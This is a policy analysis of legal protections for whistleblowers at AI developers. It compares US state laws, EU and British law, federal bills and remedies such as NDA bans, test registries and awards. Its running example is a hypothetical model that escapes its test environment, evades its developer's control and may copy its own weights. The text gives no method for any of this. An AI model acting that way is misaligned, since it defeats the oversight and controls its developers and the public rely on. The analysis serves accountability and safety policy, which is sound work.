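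A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people in charge of catastrophic risks. The engineer in the example, whose job is to test models, probably qualifies, but a colleague who trains them and happened to see the logs might not.

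The act's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. An analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the changes to the bill. The act therefore does not restrict the NDAs that developers sign with red-teamers and with outside evaluators such as METR. It also does not mention former employees, although exit agreements caused the OpenAI scandal. Someone who signs an exit agreement on their last day is still an employee, so the ban on entering into such contracts may apply. It is less certain that the act protects the same person if they speak a year later, though courts are required to interpret it liberally.

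The danger also has to be very large. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

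- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The escape fits the third category, so the engineer's protection depends on how much harm the model could do. If other tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks, the engineer would have a good case. If the model was mediocre at hacking, the engineer might honestly find the escape alarming but be unable to connect it to 50 casualties. LawAI expects this uncertainty to deter people from reporting. It also points out that several smaller incidents might not count, even if they killed hundreds of people in total.

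The engineer could also rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency. SB 53 gave developers new legal duties, so there are more breaches an employee could report. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days probably does not help the engineer, because a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

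A more promising duty requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the company had promised in its framework to stop testing after an escape, continuing would be a breach, and the engineer could report it without having to predict any deaths. Employees of a company with a vaguer framework would have less to report.

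The list of permitted recipients omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there and members of the public can report incidents there too. The contract ban protects covered employees' warnings about catastrophic risk only if the warnings go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An engineer who went to the Office of Emergency Services would have to rely on the general law, which requires a suspected breach. SB 53 does not protect warnings to journalists or to engineers at other AI companies. The state's public records law does not cover employees' reports, so their warnings reach other developers only if officials pass them on.

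Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director accused in a report does not see it. LawAI noticed that employees need only good faith to use the channel but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

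If an employee who meets the standard shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The act also requires a judge considering a temporary order against the company to take into account the chilling effect on other covered employees.

The penalties for illegal contracts are much weaker than SB 53's fines of up to $1 million, which apply to failures such as missing reports and misleading statements. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for breaking the whistleblower rules. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so an engineer on a military project may have less protection than a colleague on other work.

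From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees. These summaries will be the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk as California's law does but has no rule on contracts or whistleblowers. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers safety frameworks, incident reports, registration and penalties. An earlier version protected employees. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the March 2026 amendments removed that section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment had already removed it.

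New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the omission. It protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law, so the engineer would not need to predict 50 casualties. But that law forbids retaliation and does not ban or void NDAs. If the company sued for breach of contract, the engineer would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation or that enforcing the NDA would be against public policy.

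Illinois combines the two approaches. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* repeats California's contract ban almost word for word. It also bars developers from signing contracts that would stop covered employees from making any report that the state's general Whistleblower Act protects.

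California's law has a matching sentence, but the general law it refers to covers only reports of legal violations. Illinois's Whistleblower Act also covers good-faith reports to the government of a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An Illinois developer therefore cannot have the engineer sign an NDA that blocks a report of the escape, even if the worst plausible outcome is one death. Like New York's general law, the Illinois text goes beyond legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state whose general law does so.

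This wider rule forbids entering into such contracts but does not mention enforcing them, so it may not help someone who signed an NDA before 2027. It will also help few people at first, since most leading American developers are based in California.

SB 315 might protect some conversations with reporters. It amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for disclosing a violation of the AI law "in good faith", but does not specify who must receive the disclosure. The Whistleblower Act's three main protections specify recipients, but its protection for reporting breaches of the Illinois Bivens Act does not. A court could therefore read the omission in SB 315 as deliberate or as an oversight.

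SB 315's weak point is enforcement. Its fines do not apply to illegal contract terms, and it expressly creates no new right to sue. An engineer who was fired could bring a claim under the Whistleblower Act, but one who had only received an illegal NDA would have no obvious remedy. SB 315 also exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests but appears to cite the wrong section, which leaves it unclear whether those reports are confidential.

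The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), in force since October, instead forbids contracts that allow a developer to punish certain reports. That would cover a clause making employees forfeit equity for telling the government about a breach of law, which California's wording might not. But a simple promise of silence that mentions no penalty does not clearly break the Connecticut rule.

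The engineer would also struggle with Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out models that evade control. The model's escape would count only as evidence that it might later commit a cyberattack or another serious crime, or help someone make a weapon. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, the same amount Foot Locker paid the SEC for each of its agreements.

### The European Union

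Under Article 24 of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights the directive gives. Under Article 21, people who report in the way the directive requires do not violate any restriction on disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to think the information was necessary to reveal a breach. Member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers, so an outside evaluator or someone who had signed an exit agreement could rely on it.

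The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, but for the first eight months people who used it had to rely on other laws for protection.

The directive protects reports of breaches, including reasonable suspicions and breaches that are very likely to happen, but not reports of dangers as such. The engineer would therefore need to identify a duty that the company may have failed to meet. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks from a model's development. Continuing to test a model that had just escaped, without fixing the environment, could breach that duty.

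If the escaped model was unreleased, the company would have a serious argument that the AI Act did not yet apply, because another article exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the report falls within the law, so an honest mistake on such a difficult question should not remove the protection, though no engineer would want to answer it alone before speaking.

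An engineer can report to the employer or directly to the authorities. The engineer could go public if the authorities failed to act in time, or immediately if there was good reason to believe the danger to the public was imminent or obvious. But a right to report in Europe would be of little help to an engineer in San Francisco if the company sued over the NDA in California.

### Britain

British law suits the example better because the Employment Rights Act protects reports of danger as well as reports of legal breaches. A report can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The Act also voids contract terms that would prevent protected reports, including terms in exit agreements and settlements.

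An engineer at Google DeepMind in London would still have to show that the escape made danger likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of law, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. Many serious AI risks are less probable than that. The engineer's best argument is that the act refers to endangering people, not harming them, and that a capable model outside its controls endangers people even if it probably won't injure anyone.

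Workers may also find it hard to decide where to report, because Britain has no general AI regulator. Those who go outside the company are best protected if they choose a body from an official list and reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit. The Health and Safety Executive is on the list and handles dangers to the public from people's work, but it has far more experience with physical hazards such as scaffolding than with software that escapes human control. Workers can also report to a member of Parliament on the same terms. Those who go to a newspaper must meet further conditions to be protected, such as an exceptionally serious danger or a well-founded fear of retaliation.

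A worker who is treated badly for making a protected report can claim uncapped compensation from an employment tribunal. But the act sets no fine for employers who use a void clause. Google could therefore leave its lifetime ban on criticism in old contracts without breaking this law, even though it could not enforce the ban against a protected report about safety.

### Proposals in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whereas SB 53 does not clearly protect self-employed red-teamers or people who have left. Everyone covered by the bill could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers.

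The bill protects reports about a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no casualty threshold. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal civil servants have had a similar standard for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

The bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, which is slightly narrower than a right to report the danger itself. The engineer qualifies fairly easily, since managers dismissed the escape as a bug and carried on. Someone who called a regulator before managers had decided anything would have a weaker case. The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology. If the escaping model had copied its own weights to a poorly protected machine, the engineer could report that without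 showing any wider danger.

No contract can waive or alter the rights granted by S. 1792, and the bill overrides agreements to go to arbitration first. But unlike the SEC's rule, it does not forbid companies to write NDAs that appear to block reports, nor does it fine them for doing so. A company could leave its NDA unchanged, and an engineer who did not know about the law would have no reason to think the report was allowed.

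The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so it might not protect the engineer for handing over test logs. The federal trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. If the engineer suspected a danger but no violation, the company could argue that disclosing the logs was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not apply.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and damages that cover legal fees.

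PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill, S. 1792, as in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say it improves on the bill by covering contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already covers them. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. If the final version leaves the amendment out and S. 1792 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress.

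The Great American AI Act is broader and at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June but had not yet formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn the leading state laws on whistleblower retaliation into national standards.

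The engineer's protection would depend largely on which state's law Congress copies. A federal law modeled on California's would include its casualty threshold, while one modeled on Illinois's would protect reports of smaller dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years. If Congress adopted California's threshold and the restriction extended to Illinois's contract ban, a developer in Illinois could again ask new safety staff to sign NDAs covering an escape like this one.

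## Which remedies would work at AI developers

A remedy that works well in one industry can depend on something another industry lacks, such as a regulator that can take away a company's licence. The table shows what nine remedies depend on and grades the evidence for each. "Moderate" means good data show part of the intended effect, such as better contracts or more speech on another subject. "Weak" means the evidence consists of a few examples, general reasoning or a very small study. No remedy is graded "strong", because nobody seems to have tested any of them on hazards at AI developers.

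| Remedy | What it relies on | Do AI developers fit? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on impeding reports (SEC) | An agency that can judge tips, and laws for the tips to concern | Partly | Moderate on contracts, weak on reports |
| Protection for all safety information (nuclear) | A licensing regulator | No | Weak |
| NDA-narrowing laws | Misconduct that workers can describe without technical secrets | Seldom | Moderate, on other subjects |
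| List of protected topics (health software) | Certification that vendors need | Not yet | Weak |
| Registration and incident reports | Gaps that outsiders can see | Partly | Moderate |
| Official review of settlements | Complaints that pass through an agency | Only if Congress acts | Moderate on contracts, weak on reports |
| Ban on forfeiting vested equity | Law that treats equity as earned pay | Unclear | Weak |
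| Whistleblower awards | Large penalties to share | No | Moderate for fraud, weak for hazards |
| Voluntary promises | Staff and journalists who can embarrass the company | Yes | Weak |

### A ban on impeding reports

The SEC's rule works because the agency's staff can judge a tip about securities and securities law defines what to report. No American agency is in the same position for AI. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues note in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (2025) that AI staff have to rely on patchy state laws or try to make their concerns fit securities law. The engineer whose model escaped its test environment could tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about its controls, but the SEC would be poorly equipped to judge the escape itself.

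Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding a version of the SEC's rule to S. 1792, the Senate bill. Employers could not impose, maintain or enforce an agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" a protected report. The word "maintain" would cover old contracts that a company leaves in place, as Google DeepMind did. The test also depends on how an employee would read the clause, so a company could not defend a broad NDA by pointing out that no court would enforce it. Because S. 1792 protects reports about dangers, the ban could apply even where nobody had broken a law.

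The same proposal would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation of the bill's ban on retaliation. If the fine also applied to illegal contracts, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $100 million for one clause, whereas Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement. If 400 people had signed and each agreement counted separately, the maximum would be $40 billion. No official would impose that, so the statute should treat each contract template as one violation and add a modest sum for each person who signed it.

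Congress could instead rely on lawsuits by employees who suffer retaliation, but these have a poor record. Moberly reviewed more than 700 decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that whistleblowers won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that administrative law judges decided. These figures exclude settlements, so some other employees with good claims may have been paid.

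The ban also needs to cover people the developer doesn't employ directly. Senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues expect the same problem for staff at outside evaluators such as METR, who work for neither the developer nor one of its contractors in the usual sense. They propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues also worry about unpaid academics and red-teamers. A developer can cut off their access under its terms of service, and a rule about NDAs would not prevent that.

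Some officials could act without a new rule. In January 2025 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said it would consider restrictive NDAs when deciding whether to charge a company and what sentence to recommend, according to O'Melveny's *DOJ and OSHA Target NDAs that Undermine Whistleblower Protection Laws* (2025). A state attorney general could likewise ask to see a developer's contracts before deciding how large a fine to seek for a missed incident report.

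### Protecting safety information as such

The nuclear rule covers anything within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's responsibilities, which are very broad because the commission licenses each plant. Operators have good reason to obey the commission because they cannot run a plant without a licence. No American statute requires an AI developer to hold a licence. An AI law that copied the nuclear rule's wording would protect little, because no agency has comparable responsibilities for AI.

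Lawmakers could avoid this problem by listing the protected subjects, as the health-software rule does. A list for AI might include:

- a model evading its developer's control, even if it harms nobody
- dangerous abilities that tests reveal
- poor security for model weights
- public statements that contradict test results
- departures from the company's own safety procedures
- any other substantial and specific danger to the public

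The last item is included because any list of specific hazards will miss some. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical model that gives terrorists excellent help with conventional explosives. California's law might not protect a tester who discovered this, because its list of weapons leaves out conventional explosives.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* supports protecting workers who report departures from a company's internal procedures. This would have protected employees' complaints about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. Companies could respond by writing looser procedures, but legal minimum standards for testing would reduce that risk.

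Software vendors accept the health rule because they need federal certification, and hospitals that use uncertified software can lose Medicare money. AI developers don't need this kind of certification, but governments could put similar pressure on them by buying only from those that accept the rule.

The health rule also gives hospitals more freedom to speak than it gives a vendor's own engineers. A similar rule for AI would help evaluators and business customers more than a developer's own staff. For example, it would let METR publish its findings on GPT-5 without OpenAI's approval, as long as METR left out trade secrets. The health rule's practical effect is unproven.

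### Freeing public speech

NDA-narrowing laws have better evidence behind them than any other remedy here, but mostly for speech about how employers treat people. An AI hazard usually comes to light in a confidential test, and the company may have done nothing unlawful. To be useful at AI developers, these laws would have to cover dangers as well as illegal conduct, and they would have to separate the existence of a danger from its technical details. They could require a sentence like this invented one in every contract:

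> You may say publicly that a model endangers people, what kind of danger it poses and how the company has responded, but you may not publish model weights, source code or instructions for causing the harm.

The engineer could then say that a model had escaped and that tests had continued, but not how it got out. Companies would object that even this reveals that an unreleased model exists. Competitors do learn from such facts, so it would be reasonable to limit the right to serious dangers.

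A ban on lifetime nondisparagement clauses is simpler, because it puts no secrets at risk, but it would leave NDAs in place.

### Disclosure that needs no whistleblower

Trial registries work because anyone can see when a result is missing. AI developers could register their main safety tests in the same way. A public entry might record only that a company had begun a cyberattack test of an unnamed model and that the result was due on 3 June. If no result appeared, a regulator could ask why. California's law does not require such a register.

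Lawfare warns that laws requiring developers to publish their safety plans could backfire, because developers may redact trade secrets and details that threaten public safety. Redaction would do less harm to a register of tests, since the public would learn something from an overdue result even if it couldn't read the details. The regulator should still receive the full result.

Incident reports have a different weakness because the company decides whether an event counts. The duty to report would also have to cover near misses such as the escape. The record of drug trials suggests that companies also need to expect fines. Checking compliance should be easier in AI than in drug trials, because there are only a few frontier developers but thousands of trials.

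Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect whistleblowers to remain an important source however good a government's other tools become. Reporting duties would also help whistleblowers. If a company must report an escape and doesn't, an engineer who tells the government is reporting a suspected violation of law, so the engineer can use federal trade secret immunity to hand over the logs.

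### Officials who read the contracts

The Labor Department must approve Sarbanes-Oxley settlements, so its officials get to read them. In 2011 OSHA, the department's workplace safety agency, told its investigators to reject clauses that discouraged future reports. The parties had to remove such a clause or add an exception.

Moberly compared settlements from before and after this instruction. Among those that limited participation in government investigations, the share with a carve-out rose from 33.3% to 81.8%. The later group contained only 22 agreements, but a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. OSHA's settlements were also much more likely to include the recommended carve-out than settlements that went to administrative law judges, which suggests that the instruction to OSHA's investigators mattered. However, cases that reach a judge may differ in other ways, and the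 audit did not measure whether anyone reported more.

In 2016, OSHA issued stricter guidance warning that the phrase "except as provided by law" may not be enough to make a broad clause acceptable, because employees may not know what the law provides. JD Supra reproduces OSHA's preferred wording, which lets the signer contact the government "without prior notice" to the employer and keep any award.

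Review helps most when employees do not know what to ask for. According to Moberly, when employees objected to SandRidge Energy's ban on talking to agencies, the company changed it for them but left it in the contracts of employees who had not objected.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* says that under the bill, AI workers would first file retaliation complaints with OSHA. OSHA would therefore probably review their settlements too, and it would have leverage because it continues its investigation if the parties insist on a restrictive clause, the GAO reports. But most people who sign an exit agreement have not filed a complaint, so OSHA would never have seen OpenAI's 2023 exit papers. Congress could close this gap by making developers file their standard employment, exit and evaluation agreements with an agency. Frontier developers are so few that one small team could read all the agreements.

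### Equity

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data from before July 2026 that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. An engineer who had kept four years of that equity would have about $1 million to $1.3 million at stake, even if the share price had not risen. The fear of losing that much would outweigh almost any realistic fear of a lawsuit.

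The usual legal protection for pay may not cover equity. Gitau and colleagues point to *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. S. 1792 would give employees who suffer retaliation double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include it explicitly. They note that a $600,000 award would mean little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

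A company banned from cancelling vested equity could still apply pressure in other ways, so the ban should also stop companies from excluding people from company-run share sales, as OpenAI once threatened to do. Employees of a listed company such as Meta can sell vested shares on the stock market, but they still lose their unvested shares if they lose their jobs. Some also lose their right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and letting the employee keep working while the complaint is pending.

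Equity can also discourage employees from reporting hazards, even when no contract clause restricts them. An engineer who owns $1 million of shares and expects a report to lower the share price by 10% would expect to lose $100,000 by making it. Contract law cannot remove that loss, but a whistleblower award could offset it.

The evidence for protecting equity is weak, consisting mainly of the OpenAI episode and economic reasoning. But the remedy costs little, and it is hard to justify a company taking back someone's earned pay because they warned about a danger.

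### Awards

The SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. Under the False Claims Act, the government recovered $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2016 from cases that whistleblowers had brought, and paid them $519 million. These totals show that whistleblowers bring valuable cases, but not how many of them would have stayed silent without the money.

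Whistleblower awards depend on large penalties, which AI law mostly lacks. Princeton CITP notes that S. 1792 contains no awards and that Congress usually offers them only when it also sets standards for an industry. A single fine under California's AI law, at most $1 million, would not exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. Even if it qualified, a 30% share would be at most $300,000, about one year of the Anthropic engineer's equity. If fines were 1% of revenue, a 30% share could be $30 million at a company with $10 billion in revenue.

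Car safety is a closer comparison to AI than finance is. In 2021 the federal road safety agency paid a former Hyundai engineer more than $24 million for information about engines that could fail or catch fire. The law required carmakers to recall defective vehicles promptly, so there was a penalty from which to pay him. An AI danger that broke no law would produce no penalty, so the government would need a separate fund for rewards, and someone would have to decide how much preventing a disaster was worth.

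Large awards also attract poor tips. Two people sent the SEC thousands of tips in one year, and a new AI office with a small staff could not cope with that many. People might wait for a hazard to grow before reporting it, in the hope of a larger award. Awards therefore make more sense once Congress has created an agency and set standards.

### What companies can promise

OpenAI released most of its former staff from their nondisparagement terms within weeks of the first news report, faster than any legislature could have acted. Public pressure works unusually well on AI developers because they compete for a small number of researchers and care what those researchers think of them. But it works only on contracts that someone has leaked, and a company can reverse its decision later. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* objects that voluntary commitments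 cannot be enforced without a law.

A company can make its promise easier to enforce by signing an amendment to each old contract, which gives an employee more to rely on in court than a press statement does. A large developer can also include the promise in its published safety framework, so that breaking it might violate California's law. Publishing the contract templates would let outsiders check for terms that the announcement did not mention.

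### When the warning is itself dangerous or secret

A full account of the model's escape could include the software flaw it exploited, the prompts that led to it and the design of an unreleased model. Attackers could use the flaw, and competitors the design. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. But keeping the flaw secret is also dangerous, because other developers may be running tests in environments that have it.

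Different recipients need different parts of the account:

| Recipient | What the engineer could disclose | Who could run the channel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Everything relevant, including logs and trade secrets | A government office with secure systems and technical staff | It may not understand the report or act on it |
| Cleared intermediary | The flaw and how to fix it | An independent body with vetted experts | Current law gives the engineer no clear protection |
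| Public | The danger, its type and the company's response | Nobody | Outsiders can't easily check the claim |

In 2025 LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the regulator, provided it continued to collect information from frontier developers. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a newer possibility. A board that mainly studied past failures would be a poor recipient for an urgent warning unless it also had staff available to take the report. California's attorney general can take a company to court but would probably need outside help to interpret a test log.

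Aviation has a good model for the intermediary. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration. It removes names from pilots' reports and warns others who might face the same danger. Pilots may find NASA easier to trust because it doesn't punish them. A similar system for AI could tell every developer to check a particular component without naming the company where it had failed.

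The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs the closest existing service in AI, Third Opinion. Gitau and colleagues describe it as a way for insiders to consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. The experts can help an engineer decide whether a worry is serious, but they cannot examine confidential evidence such as logs. Congress would have to extend federal trade secret immunity to cover disclosures to an approved intermediary before anyone could safely send technical evidence to one.

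People who favour official channels worry most about secrets leaking. Bullock and Arnold call it sensible that S. 1792 protects warnings of danger only if they go to government officials or to people inside the company, although they accept that this leaves out journalists and watchdog groups "for better or worse". LawAI adds that companies would worry less about their secrets if a secure government channel were the only protected one. This argument is persuasive for dangerous technical details, but less so for the basic fact that a danger exists, because regulators can fail, as the Macktal and Olivieri cases showed.

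Supporters of broader speech rights generally accept some limits on public disclosure. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* would make publication a last resort where a company has an adequate anonymous process, and otherwise leave employees free to go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information in three situations: when an earlier report has not led to adequate action, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The futility condition is the loosest, since a distrustful employee could nearly always claim to meet it. Requiring such an employee to consult the intermediary first would be a fair compromise.

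Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised the main objection from inside the companies. In his reply to the letter, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that disclosing confidential information from AI labs "can be outright dangerous". He also argued that lab leaders had let staff discuss AI risks freely in public because they trusted the staff to keep the companies' secrets. If that trust broke down, people inside the companies might become less candid with one another. Safety teams would then know less, which could do more harm than a few extra warnings would prevent.

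There is little evidence on how likely this is. Removing noncompetes from recruiters' contracts led to no detectable leaks, but those recruiters still had a duty of confidentiality. Staff still speak publicly about AI risk in general. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July. But people cannot learn from a general warning which model escaped or what to fix.

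Companies can discourage candour by punishing people for internal warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the company reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security and later told him that the memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe his account will be less willing to write to the board. Specialists who spoke to the GAO wanted reporting channels that managers cannot track, and one said that some organisations put a known retaliator in charge of these channels.

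The public seldom needs the details that make a disclosure dangerous, which narrows the disagreement. The engineer should be able to tell the regulator everything at any time without notifying the company, and to tell the intermediary whatever other developers need to protect themselves. A public statement could wait until those channels had failed or the danger was imminent, and it would leave out the method.

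A few facts are dangerous to publish even without details. If a tester finds that a cheap, widely available model can help design a new virus, other people could learn what to try from a public announcement. The law should not protect a public announcement in that case, so it is more important that the tester has a second official recipient to report to if the first does nothing.
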